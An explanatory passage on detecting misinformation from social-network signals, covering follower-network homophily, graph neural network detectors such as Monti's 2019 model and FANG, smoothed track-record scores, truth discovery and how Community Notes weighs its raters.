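Homophily is the tendency of similar accounts to connect. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) measures it as the probability that a link joins two accounts from the same group. This probability should be compared with what random linking would produce. If two groups are equally large, random linking would join members of the same group 50% of the time, so 80% shows strong sorting. If one group holds 90% of the accounts, random linking would produce 82%.

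Neighbours in a follower network are alike for several reasons. People choose to follow others who share their interests, and they cut ties with those who don't. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reviews evidence that Americans online mostly connect with supporters of their own party, and attributes this partly to users blocking accounts from the other side. Followers can also change what an account posts. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, ran a field study of 1,308 Twitter users and two online experiments. They found that people share partisan news partly because they expect like-minded followers to approve, and hold back news that might upset followers who disagree.

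A detector can make predictions without identifying which process is at work. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of accounts are unreliable, that 60% of the accounts they follow are also unreliable, and that only 5% of the accounts followed by reliable users are unreliable. A new account has posted nothing, but one of the accounts it follows, picked at random, is unreliable. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.05, or 12, so the probability that the new account is unreliable rises from 10% to 57%. The main attraction of follower networks is that they provide evidence about new accounts, which have no posting history but may have followed 50 others on their first day.

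Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, gave 816 public figures and organisations a falsity score from 0 to 1, based on PolitiFact's verdicts on their statements. They then gave each Twitter user the average score of those the user followed. A user who followed three of them, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, would get 0.4.

Among about 3,000 users, this average accounted for 53% of the variation in the quality of the news sites they shared when professional fact-checkers rated the sites, and 29% when a politically balanced panel of ordinary Americans did. The 53% figure is high for a method that doesn't use a user's own posts. But the method describes people's habits over many links, so it can't show whether any one post is true.

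### How a graph neural network passes messages

A graph neural network extends this averaging. It represents each point in a graph by combining the point's own features with those of its neighbours, and training decides how to combine them. For a follower network, the procedure is:

1. Give every account a list of numbers, such as its age, its badge and the averaged word vectors of its description.
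2. For each account, collect the lists of its neighbours. These are the "messages".
3. Combine the messages into a single list, usually by averaging them.
4. Mix that list with the account's own to produce a new list.
5. Repeat, so that information from neighbours' neighbours arrives in the second round.
6. Feed the final lists to a classifier, compare its verdicts with the truth labels, and adjust all the weights to reduce the errors.

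In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

new list = f(A × own list + B × average of neighbours' lists)

where A and B are tables of weights that the model learns, and f is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose each list holds one number, an estimate of the account's reliability. An account has 0.8, and its three neighbours have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.3. If the model weights the account and the average equally, the new estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Some models instead count the account as one of its own neighbours and average all four numbers, which gives 0.425. The choice matters a great deal for a reliable account with unreliable neighbours.

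The neighbours change at the same time. If the account at 0.8 is their only neighbour, they move to 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. After a second round, all four accounts lie between 0.525 and 0.575, and the account that started at 0.8 is nearly indistinguishable from the one that started at 0.2. Engineers call this oversmoothing, and it is one reason many of these models stop after two or three rounds. A trained model passes long lists of numbers instead of the single scores in this example, and it can learn to give neighbours little weight, or even to count a feature against an account when its neighbours have it.

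Many models also learn to treat neighbours unequally, a technique known as attention. The model computes a relevance score e for each neighbour and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of neighbour j = exp(e_j) / sum of exp(e_k) over all neighbours k

If the neighbour at 0.4 gets a weight of 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each, the neighbours' average becomes 0.37 and the account's new estimate is 0.585. Rath and colleagues used their trust measures to set these weights and passed the credibility features as messages, so a trusted neighbour's features counted for more.

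### The 2019 detector

In *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (2019), Monti, Frasca and colleagues built an influential early detector of this kind on a real follower network. They started with claims that Snopes, PolitiFact and BuzzFeed had checked, and dropped those with mixed verdicts. Trained annotators decided whether each linked article supported or denied its claim, so an article that denied a false claim counted as true. The final dataset had 1,084 claims, which about 202,000 accounts spread on Twitter between May 2013 and January 2018. About 2.4 million follow links connected these accounts.

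The tweets formed 158,951 cascades, each made up of a tweet that linked to an article and all its retweets. For every story, the researchers drew a graph with one point per tweet. They joined two tweets if one author followed the other or if the story had probably passed between them, and recorded which of these relations held and in which direction.

The researchers had to estimate the path each story took from user to user. If a retweeter followed anyone who had already tweeted in the cascade, they assumed the story came from the most recent of those people. Otherwise they assigned it to the earlier participant with the most followers. The model ran two rounds of message passing with attention, averaged the results over all the tweets and produced a probability that the story was false.

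About 83% of the articles were true. Using 24 hours of spreading data, the model reached a ROC AUC of 92.7% for whole stories, which had about 141 cascades each, and 88.3% for single cascades. The single-cascade test included only the 5,976 cascades with at least six tweets, fewer than 4% of the total, because scores were lower on smaller ones. The average cascade had 2.79 tweets, so the 88.3% applies to posts that had already spread unusually widely.

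Monti and colleagues tested which features mattered by dividing them into four groups and removing the groups in turn. Profile features (such as the description, the badge and the registration date) and "network and spreading" features were the most important, and the two groups together scored close to 90%. For single cascades, removing the tweets' text improved performance by 4%. Fifteen articles had produced a fifth of the cascades, and the model had apparently learned their wording. The published 88.3% comes from a version without the text.

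The model passed 90% on whole stories after only about two hours of spreading and stopped improving after about 15 hours. On single cascades, its performance levelled off after seven hours, when the cascades had reached about 91% of their final size.

The researchers also trained the model on older stories and tested it on newer ones. Performance on whole stories fell slightly once the average gap between training and test dates exceeded 180 days, while performance on single cascades had fallen by only 4% after 260 days. The researchers suggest that small cascades forced the model to learn simpler patterns, which distinguish stories less well but stay useful for longer.

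These results are encouraging, but each test period contained only 73 articles on average. At the overall rate, about a dozen of those would have been false, which is too few to detect a modest decline. The follow links may also have been newer than the stories. Twitter's interface returned an account's current follow list without dates, so two people who met through a false story in 2014 could appear to have been connected before it.

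The paper's network map shows accounts that mostly shared true stories in one large cluster and accounts that mostly shared false ones in another. Some of this clustering probably reflects homophily in reliability, but people also often retweet accounts they follow. Both accounts then get credit or blame for the same story, so a single retweet can make two neighbours look similar on the map.

Monti and colleagues conjectured that their model might work across languages and countries, since it relied mainly on connections and how posts spread. They also expected it to be hard to attack, because a deceiver can rewrite a post alone but needs many other people to cooperate to change how it spreads. They tested neither conjecture. The second assumes that connections are expensive, but followers can be bought.

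### What the follow links add

The 2019 study cannot show how much of its success came from the follower network. Its "network and spreading" group combined follow links and follower counts with retweet times, the shape of the cascade and the numbers of replies and likes, and the removal test took out the whole group at once. Removing the network and spreading features separately would not have fully isolated the network's contribution either, because the researchers had used the follow links to estimate the spreading paths.

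The best clue is that the model's score was much higher after one hour than at zero hours. At zero hours, the model had only the tweets that started each cascade, and the paper describes this version as relying on profiles, activity and content. Monti and colleagues took the jump as evidence that spreading patterns matter. They may be right, but the extra hour also added many more accounts. As the profile studies showed, averaging over more sharers can make a tiny difference in account age decisive, even if the model has no data on who follows whom.

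A cleaner test would keep the accounts and retweet times but scramble the links. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, did something similar with the PolitiFact and GossipCop collections, where links stand for retweets and replies. After they rewired the links at random, graph models, including one based on the 2019 design, still scored above 90% on GossipCop. Shuffling the features among stories lowered scores far more, and two of the models then did no better than guessing. More than three quarters of the points in these graphs are one step from the story, so the graphs had hardly any structure for the rewiring to remove. The result shows that a graph model can score well without making much use of its graph, though it doesn't prove that follow links were useless in 2019.

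*FANG* (Nguyen, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2020) used follow links more directly. Its graph contained 1,054 articles, the 442 sources that published them and about 54,000 Twitter accounts, each described by the words in its bio. Links showed which sources published which articles, which sources cited each other, which accounts followed each other and what position an account took on an article. A language model sorted positions into neutral support, negative support and denial, with a separate category for accounts that only repeated the headline.

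Follow links entered the model in two places. They carried messages, so that an account's representation included those of its neighbours. They also shaped the training through a "proximity loss", a penalty that is high when nearby accounts have dissimilar lists of numbers or distant ones have similar lists. For a nearby pair, the penalty is

−log(1 / (1 + e^(−s)))

where s is the similarity of the two lists. A similarity of 2 costs 0.13 and a similarity of −2 costs 2.13, so training pulls neighbours together. FANG therefore assumes homophily from the start. It also treats every follow as mutual, so a person who follows a celebrity gets the same kind of link as two old friends.

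The table gives the ROC AUC of FANG and competing models on articles that Snopes or PolitiFact had checked. CSI, an earlier model, processes the sequence of accounts engaging with an article but does not use message passing.

| Model | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Article text alone | 0.553 |
| CSI without timing | 0.668 |
| CSI | 0.691 |
| Standard graph neural network | 0.706 |
| FANG without timing | 0.718 |
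| FANG without the training signal from positions | 0.741 |
| FANG | 0.752 |

The text model was barely better than guessing, so beating it was easy. Removing the times of engagements lowered FANG's score by 0.034, and removing the part of its training that used accounts' positions lowered it by 0.011. The second drop was larger with less training data, at about 6% of the score when the model had 30% of the data. Neither test changed the follow links. Nguyen and colleagues showed that a graph with follow links worked better than CSI, but most of its other links were unrelated to following.

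*SCARLET* comes closer to isolating the network's contribution. Rath and colleagues collected follow lists for accounts that had spread ten false stories identified by Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, and tried to predict which accounts in the network were spreaders. With equal numbers of spreaders and non-spreaders, a method that used only trust and credibility features was right 52% of the time, close to chance. A method that used only the network's structure was right 69% of the time, and the full model reached 88%.

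The way the researchers collected the data may account for much of this. They downloaded the spreaders' lists of followers and followed accounts, and the other accounts in the network are the people on those lists. The data for one false story contains 2,584 spreaders, about 1.8 million other accounts and 5.3 million links. If every link involves a spreader, that is about 2,000 links per spreader and three per other account. A structural method could find the spreaders by looking for accounts with complete lists. The task was also to predict who would retweet a story already known to be false, not to judge whether a new story is true.

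The value of follow links for detecting false posts remains uncertain. The most direct evidence that they carry useful information is the simple average in Mosleh and Rand, because nothing other than the follow links could have produced the prediction.

### Why newer detectors use other links

Detectors that use real follow links have become rare. A late example is *Stand for Something or Fall for Everything* (2023), which predicts whether a user will spread misinformation in the next period. Its graph includes paths in which one user follows another, and it draws on *MuMiN* (2022), a collection of 21 million tweets linked to 13,000 fact-checked claims in 41 languages.

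Newer models usually infer connections from public interactions. Siddique, Bewong and colleagues (2026), in *SMSD*, defined a social network to include follower relationships but built their graph from retweets, replies and mentions. Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*, linked users who had commented on each other's posts or replied to each other. They say they avoided profile data and follower counts because this information is often missing or inaccurate, and using it may compromise privacy.

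Cost is another obstacle. Kurek and colleagues report that X supplies follower lists only on its Enterprise tier, which started at $42,000 a month. Twitter used to give researchers these lists for free. Bluesky's open protocol still lets anyone collect follower lists, but misinformation there has been too scarce to train a good detector. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found links to low-credibility sites in 0.08% of posts, and ten accounts had posted 62% of those links. A model trained on that sample might learn little besides how to recognize followers of those ten accounts.

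Interactions are an imperfect replacement for follow data. A reply may be a rebuttal, and someone who quotes a false post to correct it will appear next to its author in the graph. Siddique and colleagues partly address this by labelling an account as a spreader only if most of its interactions with a false claim support it. Interaction graphs also leave out anyone who reads without posting. In the Reddit data that Karnam and colleagues used, 27% of users were absent from the training period. They gave these users stand-in representations based on existing users, which raised the macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for true and false posts) by around 9–10% for users with no history at all. A follow list might have given the model direct information about those users.

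Scores have nevertheless risen well beyond those of 2020. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents DAUD, a detector that uses a language model to summarise articles and to describe users from the news they have shared and commented on. After training on all three of the study's subjects, DAUD reached a ROC AUC of 98% on politics, 95% on entertainment and 96% on COVID-19. The researchers also reran FANG, which scored 79%, 63% and 64%. These scores may slightly understate FANG's performance, because the study's data consist of articles and engagements, so FANG may have run without its follow links.

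When the researchers withheld one subject from training and tested on it, DAUD's scores fell to 79%, 75% and 74%, though it was still the best of the models they compared. This test is much like the first week of a new epidemic, when a detector has to work on a subject it wasn't trained on.

### Politics, language and region

People who follow each other often vote the same way, speak the same language and live in the same area. A graph model that appears to recognise unreliable accounts may only be detecting one of these similarities. Mosleh and Rand found that users who followed less truthful public figures also tended to be more conservative, as estimated from the accounts they followed. The same list of public figures could also be used to measure ideology. When the researchers replaced the figures' falsity scores with −1 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans, the resulting average had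 a correlation of 0.86 with an established measure of ideology.

One reply is that prediction needs only correlation. If accounts in one part of the network post more falsehoods, a post from there is more likely to be false, whatever brought those accounts together. Sometimes where followers live is the right evidence. A dozen followers in Iloca make it more likely that an author is there and can see the sea, even if none of them is especially truthful.

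Mosleh and Rand also answer part of the objection with data. When they held estimated ideology constant, the link between following untruthful figures and sharing low-quality news hardly weakened (the coefficient went from −0.73 to −0.71), while the coefficient for ideology shrank from −0.55 to −0.02. The result was similar when the politically balanced panel rated the news sites. So the follow lists contained information about sharing habits that a left–right scale did not capture. But the ideology estimate is imprecise, so some political information probably remained in the exposure score. PolitiFact's choice of statements to check also affects every falsity score.

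The reply fails if the correlation comes from the labels. Suppose fact-checkers in one language publish mostly "false" verdicts, while those in another also confirm many true claims. A model trained on both could learn to recognise speakers of the first language and would do well on any test drawn from the same archives. On the platform itself, it would rate ordinary posts by those speakers as less credible.

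A detector that uses follower networks only to identify an account's community cannot distinguish between members of that community. If 12% of posts in one political community and 4% in another, equally active one are false, the detector would give every post in the first a 12% chance of being false and every post in the second a 4% chance. Its ROC AUC would be 0.64 overall, which suggests modest skill, but 0.5 within each community, because the most careful member would get the same estimate as the most careless. An operator can detect this problem by calculating the AUC separately for each community.

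The correlation can also reverse, as it did for account age. If the next election's false stories circulate mostly in the other community and the two rates swap, the same model's AUC falls to 0.36, and reversing its ranking would give better results. This can happen even if the follower network barely changes.

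## Track records of correct and incorrect posts

Past posts can show which members of a community are careful and which are careless. If fact-checkers have judged enough of an account's posts, a detector can estimate the account's reliability directly by counting the mistakes, instead of inferring it from a bio or follower list.

### From a count to a score

The simplest score is the number of false posts divided by the number of checked posts. An account with 30 false posts out of 100 checked scores 30%, which is reasonable. But an account with one checked post scores either 0% or 100%, and neither figure is reliable. A list of the platform's worst accounts by this score would therefore consist mostly of accounts with only one checked post.

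The usual remedy is smoothing, which mixes the account's record with the platform's average. Suppose that 5% of posts are false. Each account then starts with an imaginary record of 20 posts, one of them false, and the detector adds the real posts to it:

score = (1 + false posts) / (20 + checked posts)

Statisticians call the imaginary record a Beta(1, 19) prior. A Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible error rate is, and its two numbers act here as counts of false and true posts. The formula gives the average of that distribution once it includes the real posts. Some illustrative records show the effect:

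| False posts | Checked posts | Simple score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 5.0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 13.3% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 25.8% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 29.5% |

A smoothed score can replace the base rate in Bayes' rule because it estimates how often this particular account is wrong. Compared with the platform's 5% base rate, a record of one false post out of one doubles the odds that the next post is false, and a record of 30 out of 100 multiplies them by 6.6. Even the account with 30 false posts is right about three times out of four, so its record is a good reason to check its next post but not to delete it unread.

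The size of the imaginary record also affects the score, as does its average. With 200 imaginary posts, ten of them false, the account with 30 false posts out of 100 would score 13.3%. A large imaginary record works better on a platform where accounts differ little in reliability, because an unusual record there is probably due to chance. A small one works better where most accounts are nearly always right and a few are nearly always wrong.

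Smoothing doesn't correct for how fact-checkers choose posts. Suppose an account has published 1,000 posts, a fact-checker picked the ten that looked most dubious, and six of those were false. The simple score is 60% and the smoothed score 23%. If the other 990 posts are true, the account is wrong 0.6% of the time. The score describes only the account's dubious-looking posts, so it may help in judging the next one of those but will mislead about the account's other posts.

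### When an account changes

A long record makes a score stable, which is a drawback when the account changes. If an account has 200 correct posts and then publishes five false ones in a row, its score is 6/225, or 2.7%, and the detector still rates it as safer than the average account. The score would not pass 5% until the eleventh false post. A hacker or a new owner could do a lot of damage in that time, and some people build good records in order to exploit them.

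A detector can give old posts less weight, for example by halving the weight of every check each fortnight. If the 200 correct posts were eight weeks old, they would count as 12.5, and the five new false posts would raise the score to 16%. But false posts lose weight too, so the account with 30 false posts out of 100 could lower its score from 25.8% to 11% by posting nothing for eight weeks.

### Weighing accounts against each other

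Track records also help when accounts contradict each other. Suppose an account is right with probability p, whether the claim at issue is true or false. If the sea has reached Iloca, the account reports a flood with probability p. If it hasn't, the account reports one anyway with probability 1 − p. A report therefore multiplies the odds that the flood is real by p / (1 − p), and a denial divides them by the same amount. For independent accounts these ratios multiply, so in logarithms each account adds or subtracts the weight

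weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

An account that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. One that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41, so one 90% account counts as much as about 5.4 of the 60% accounts. If the odds of a flood were even beforehand, and one 90% account reports a flood while five 60% accounts deny it, the probability of a flood is 54%. A sixth denial makes a flood less likely than not. An account that is right 50% of the time has no weight, because it is no more accurate than a coin toss. One that is right 30% of the time has a negative weight, so its denial is evidence that the flood is real.

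Another reason to smooth is that, without smoothing, an account with three correct posts out of three has a p of 1 and an infinite weight, so no number of other accounts could outvote it.

An account's accuracy, p, has to be estimated from claims comparable to the one being checked. If an account is right in 95% of all its posts but only 60% of disputed ones, using p = 0.95 in a dispute gives it about seven times the log-odds weight it should have.

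### Copies and shares

The assumption that accounts report independently often fails on social media. If six accounts that are each right 60% of the time independently report a flood, even odds rise to 11.4 to 1, a probability of 92%. If five of them copied the sixth, there is only one report, and the probability is 60%. A program that counted each repetition as a separate witness would have rated the false tsunami warning for Valparaíso as very well supported.

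Shared mistakes can reveal that accounts are copying. Accurate accounts agree on true claims because they describe the same events, so that agreement is weak evidence of copying. But two independent accounts that are each wrong 10% of the time should both be wrong about the same claim only about 1% of the time. If they share mistakes on 8% of claims, one is probably copying the other, or both are copying a third. A few shared mistakes don't prove copying, because some false claims are convincing enough to mislead accounts independently.

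People may share a post because it is funny or outrageous, or because a friend wrote it, without believing it is true. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* points out that a retweet takes one click and often no reading. In its data from X, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46% for those linking to high-credibility sites. The rest was likes, retweets and quotes. A detector that treated likes and retweets as votes for truth would therefore tend to favour posts linking to low-credibility sites.

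The same problem affects the sharer's own track record. If a detector counts every shared falsehood as an error, the record measures what the account shares, which may differ from what its owner would assert. The record is still useful for predicting what the account will share next.

### Estimating claims and reliability together

The weights above require someone to have measured each account's reliability already. Truth discovery is the name for methods that estimate the truth of claims and the reliability of sources at the same time, without any truth labels. A simple version works as follows:

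1. Treat the majority view of each claim as a provisional verdict.
2. Score each account by how often it agrees with the verdicts.
3. Recalculate the verdicts, weighting each account by ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose accounts A, B and C judge 20 claims. They all agree on two. B disagrees with the other two on eight claims, C on another eight and A on the remaining two. Measured against the majority, A is right on 18 claims and B and C on 12 each, which gives weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. A now outweighs the other two together, so the two verdicts that went against A flip. A's score rises to 20 out of 20, B and C fall to ten each, and the program's verdicts match A's from then on.

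That may be the right answer, since B and C are behaving much as if they were guessing at random. But nobody has checked any of the claims. The program has measured only how much the accounts agree, and in two rounds it has raised its rating of one account from fairly good to infallible.

Dawid and Skene's classic method, developed in 1979 for clinicians whose assessments of the same patient differed, gives each claim a probability instead of a firm verdict. It also estimates each account's error rates separately for true and false claims. An account that calls everything false catches every false claim but is wrong about every true one, and a single accuracy figure would hide that difference. Smoothing can keep any account's estimated accuracy from reaching 100%.

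In 2012, Wang and colleagues adapted the approach to reports from large numbers of people, most of whom mention only a few events. Their model estimates how likely each source is to report a claim if it is true and if it is false. Suppose a resident reports 2% of true claims and 1% of false ones. A report from this person doubles the odds that the claim is true, while silence barely changes them, multiplying them by 0.98/0.99. The small effect of silence is reasonable because most people who didn't mention a flood in Iloca were asleep or somewhere else.

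All these methods have to assume that most sources do better than chance, because the pattern of agreement would look the same if every verdict were reversed and every good source were a bad one. If a coordinated majority pushes a falsehood, the methods will rate the people who contradict it as less reliable.

### Learning whose flags to trust

A platform can also use readers' track records of liking or reporting posts. In *Some Like it Hoax* (2017), Tacchini and colleagues classified Facebook posts as hoaxes or not using only the list of users who had liked each one. One of their methods was a logistic regression with a weight for every user. The other alternated between updating estimates for posts and for users, much as truth discovery does, but started from some posts with known labels. Both worked very well. However, the researchers labelled each post by whether it came from a conspiracy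 page or a science page. The experiment therefore showed that the two kinds of page have different audiences, which is easier than showing that an audience can tell a true post from a false one.

A flag, a user's report that a post is false, is closer to a judgement about truth. Its value as evidence depends on what else the user flags. Suppose 5% of posts are false, and one user flags 30% of the false posts they see and 1% of the true ones. A flag from this user raises the probability that a post is false from 5% to 61%. If another user flags 30% of all posts from the opposing party, whether true or false, their flag leaves the probability at 5%.

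*Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek et al., 2018) describes a system that learns how accurately each user flags false posts. Each day it sends a few posts to an expert, blocks those the expert finds false, and uses the verdicts to update its estimates of users' accuracy. The system has to balance checking the posts that look most likely to be false against checking those that would reveal most about the flaggers. If it relied only on users already rated as accurate, it might never identify a newcomer who was better. It therefore picks a random value for each user's accuracy from the range consistent with the evidence and acts as if that value were correct. Users with short records have wide ranges, so some of them get a chance to show that they are accurate. The researchers tested the system with simulated flags, which left open how real people would flag.

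### How Community Notes treats its raters

The best-known working system of this kind is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not, and an algorithm decides which notes to publish. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the current version. The core model predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

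rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program fits all these numbers to millions of ratings at once. Suppose the average is 0.3, the rater's generosity 0.1, the note's helpfulness 0.2 and its viewpoint 0.5. The model predicts that a rater with a viewpoint of 0.6 will give the note 0.9 and an equally generous rater at −0.6 will give it 0.3, because of their different viewpoints. A note appears under a post only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some other tests. It therefore needs support from people who usually disagree.

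Like the Beta prior, the model includes an imaginary record, which Laprevotte calculates is equivalent to starting every note with about nine "ghost ratings" of zero helpfulness. After adjusting for raters' generosity and viewpoint, a note with nine real ratings needs an average of 0.80 to reach the threshold, while a note with 90 needs only 0.44. This makes it harder for a few enthusiastic friends to get a note published, but it can also hold back well-rated notes that stop receiving ratings. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, about 530,000 notes had passed every test except the helpfulness threshold, and a third of them had a high enough average but too few ratings. Among the older notes in that group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Since November 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

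The system also keeps a track record for each rater. An older version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula:

rater score = (matches − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / valid ratings

A match is a rating that agreed with the note's final status. A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and, for newer notes, before the note received a status, so nobody can gain by copying a known result. The second round of scoring, which determines the note's status, excludes raters who score below 0.66. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) calls this a "helpfulness filter". A rater with 15 matches out of 20 scores 0.75 and counts in full, while one with 13 scores 0.65 and doesn't count. If the first rater had also called one abusive note helpful, the score would be 0.25.

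This score is again the simple ratio, without smoothing. The rules require at least ten ratings in total, but only one has to be valid. A rater with a single valid rating scores 1 if it matched the final status, and scores 0 and is excluded if it did not. Smoothing would have kept both scores close to the average.

A bigger difficulty is that the ratings determine the final status. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring raters on agreement with the outcome teaches them to predict it instead of reporting what they think. In their model, a rating is a weighted average of the rater's own view and the expected consensus. If a rater thinks a note deserves 0.9, expects the consensus to be 0.3 and gives 60% of the weight to their own view, they will rate it 0.66.

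The researchers looked for this behaviour after September 2022, when X began tying contributors' privileges to such scores. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and helpful ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes by about 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else.

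These changes fit the theory, but other events at around the same time may also explain them. According to the paper, the definition of "helpful" became looser then, and Musk bought Twitter that October. Raters may also have become less partisan for better reasons than fear of losing their privileges. Comparing raters who were already active with newcomers helps a little, because the established raters' viewpoints moved more.

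Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method fits the model once, measures how far each rater's ratings are from its predictions, then refits it, weighting each rater by 1 divided by their average squared error. A rater who typically misses by 0.1 gets a weight of 100, and one who misses by 0.5 gets a weight of 4. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep their influence. On later ratings, the new method's average error was 5.7% lower and its median error was 28% lower.

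The improvement is in predicting ratings, and it may not mean better judgements about the posts. For example, a rater who marks nearly every note helpful is easy to predict. Someone would still have to check some of the notes to find out which raters are usually right.

### Does past behaviour predict future behaviour?

A track record is useful only if accounts that have posted falsehoods tend to keep posting them. *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov et al., 2024) found that well under 1% of a large panel of registered US voters shared most of the panel's links to fake news sites during the 2020 election. This concentration is encouraging, but it doesn't establish persistence, because a different small group could be responsible each month.

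Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, tested how well rankings of accounts predict who will spread misinformation later. They used two collections of tweets about COVID-19 from 2020 and 2021, and counted links to sites with a NewsGuard score of 39 or less as low-credibility. They ranked accounts using the first 80% of retweets, then counted the low-credibility retweets in the last 20% in which a top-ranked account was the author or the retweeter.

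In the Italian collection of about 52,000 users, the top ten accounts in the best rankings were involved in 45.8% of the later low-credibility retweets, and the top three in about a third. Only 2.9% of those retweets were between two accounts that were both absent from the earlier period. Results were similar in the larger multilingual collection.

Giving more weight to recent posts seems to help identify the few most active accounts more than the rest. One of the rankings used the h-index, a measure borrowed from academic citations. An account with an h-index of 10 has ten low-credibility posts with at least ten retweets each. When the h-index was calculated over the whole period, the top ten accounts were involved in 40.4% of the later retweets. Another version calculated it for each fortnight and averaged the new value equally with the previous running score, so that old activity lost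 half its weight every two weeks. Its top ten accounts were involved in 45.8% of the later retweets. For the top 100 accounts, the plain h-index did better, with 66.7% compared with 60.0%.

The study ranks accounts by how much low-credibility material they spread, not by how often they are wrong. In an invented example, one account has 50 false posts out of 1,000 and another has 15 out of 20. The first has spread more falsehoods, so a moderator trying to reduce the total should look at it first. But its next post has about a 5% chance of being false, compared with 40% for the second account after smoothing. A detector judging single posts needs this probability, which the study didn't measure.

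Some of the persistence in sharing low-credibility links may also be automatic. An outlet's own account links to the outlet's site every day, and if NewsGuard rates the site at 20 out of 100, every such link counts as low-credibility whatever the article says. A prediction that the account will share low-credibility links next month is almost certain to come true, but this shows only that the account still belongs to the same outlet.

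A more direct test would score accounts on their checked posts up to some date, then check a random sample of their later posts. If the scores are accurate, about a quarter of the later posts from accounts with scores near 25% should be false. This test requires far more checked posts than most accounts have.

### Too few labels

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* studied 40.3 million posts by 4.3 million accounts during the 2024 US election campaign. It could label 2.2% of the posts, nearly 890,000, which is about one label for every five accounts. Most of the accounts therefore could not have a track record, and the average account with one would have very few labelled posts.

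The labelled posts are also unrepresentative. Of all posts, 0.82% had low-credibility links and 1.38% had high-credibility links, so 37% of the labelled posts were low-credibility. A detector that took its prior from the labelled posts would start every new account with an estimated low-credibility rate of 37%.

Labelling accounts instead of posts saves some work. *Multilevel User Credibility Assessment in Social Networks* (Moradi and Chehreghani, 2023) assigns each news site's NewsGuard score to the site's Twitter account. Ordinary users have no news site, so they get no score. The score also isn't an error rate, because 22 of its 100 points are for avoiding repeated false content and another 25 are for transparency about matters such as ownership and advertising. A site could repeatedly publish falsehoods and still score 78 if it met every other criterion.

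Professional fact-checkers could fill some of the gap, but they have lost one of their main ways to get their work onto the platforms. In 2025 Meta stopped paying outside organisations to check Facebook and Instagram posts in the United States and replaced the programme with a version of Community Notes. Meta's *Community Notes* page says the company will consider "transitioning away from our third-party fact checking program" in other countries once it is confident that notes work well there.

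Community notes are a weak source of track records. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes and Meta about 6%. Rating notes also takes volunteers a good deal of time. R Street (2026), an American think tank, calculated that each successful note written by a human took 908 ratings, compared with 304 for notes written by AI systems. A note normally marks a post as misleading, but a post without one may be true or may have gone unnoticed. Notes can therefore be used to count an account's false posts, but not to calculate what share of its checked posts were false.

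### Accounts without a history

A new account has no past posts to check, no matter how many fact-checkers are available. Such "cold" accounts made up 27% of users in Karnam and colleagues' Reddit data.

The "history" in that study is each user's position in the network of replies, not a count of their true and false posts. A program turned this position into 128 numbers, which are similar for people who talk to the same people. A graph neural network combined these numbers with the text of the post and its comments. Adding the history raised accuracy on Reddit by 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the type of network, and by about 3 points on GossipCop.

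The program built a stand-in for a new user who wrote a post by finding the most similar posts in the training data and averaging the numbers that represented their authors. For a new commenter, it did the same with people who had written similar comments in similar discussions. The table shows how accurate one of the three types of network was on Reddit, by how many of the people in a discussion were in the training data.

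| Known users | Test posts | Text only | Text and history | With stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 31,327 | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| Some, up to half | 63,915 | 83% | 90% | 88% |
| None | 21,397 | 69% | 69% | 76% |

When the model had no data on anyone in the discussion, adding track records without stand-ins did not improve accuracy in one type of network and lowered it by 3 points in the other two. Accuracy fell because every unknown user received the same average numbers, which the model treated as informative. Adding stand-ins raised accuracy to between 72% and 76%, better than text alone in all three types of network.

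Part of the drop in the bottom row is unrelated to history, since the text-only model also did much worse there. In that row, 41% of the posts were false, compared with 26% and 21% in the other two rows. Labelling every post true would have been right 59% of the time in the bottom row and 79% in the middle one.

It is also unclear how much the history reveals about reliability. The Reddit collection labels posts largely by the forum they come from, and people who reply to each other tend to use the same forums, so the network may help the model to recognise the forum. The stand-ins contain no information about the new user beyond the new post. They are a useful way to compare that post with older ones, and the improvement is real, but they don't show whether the user tends to be right.

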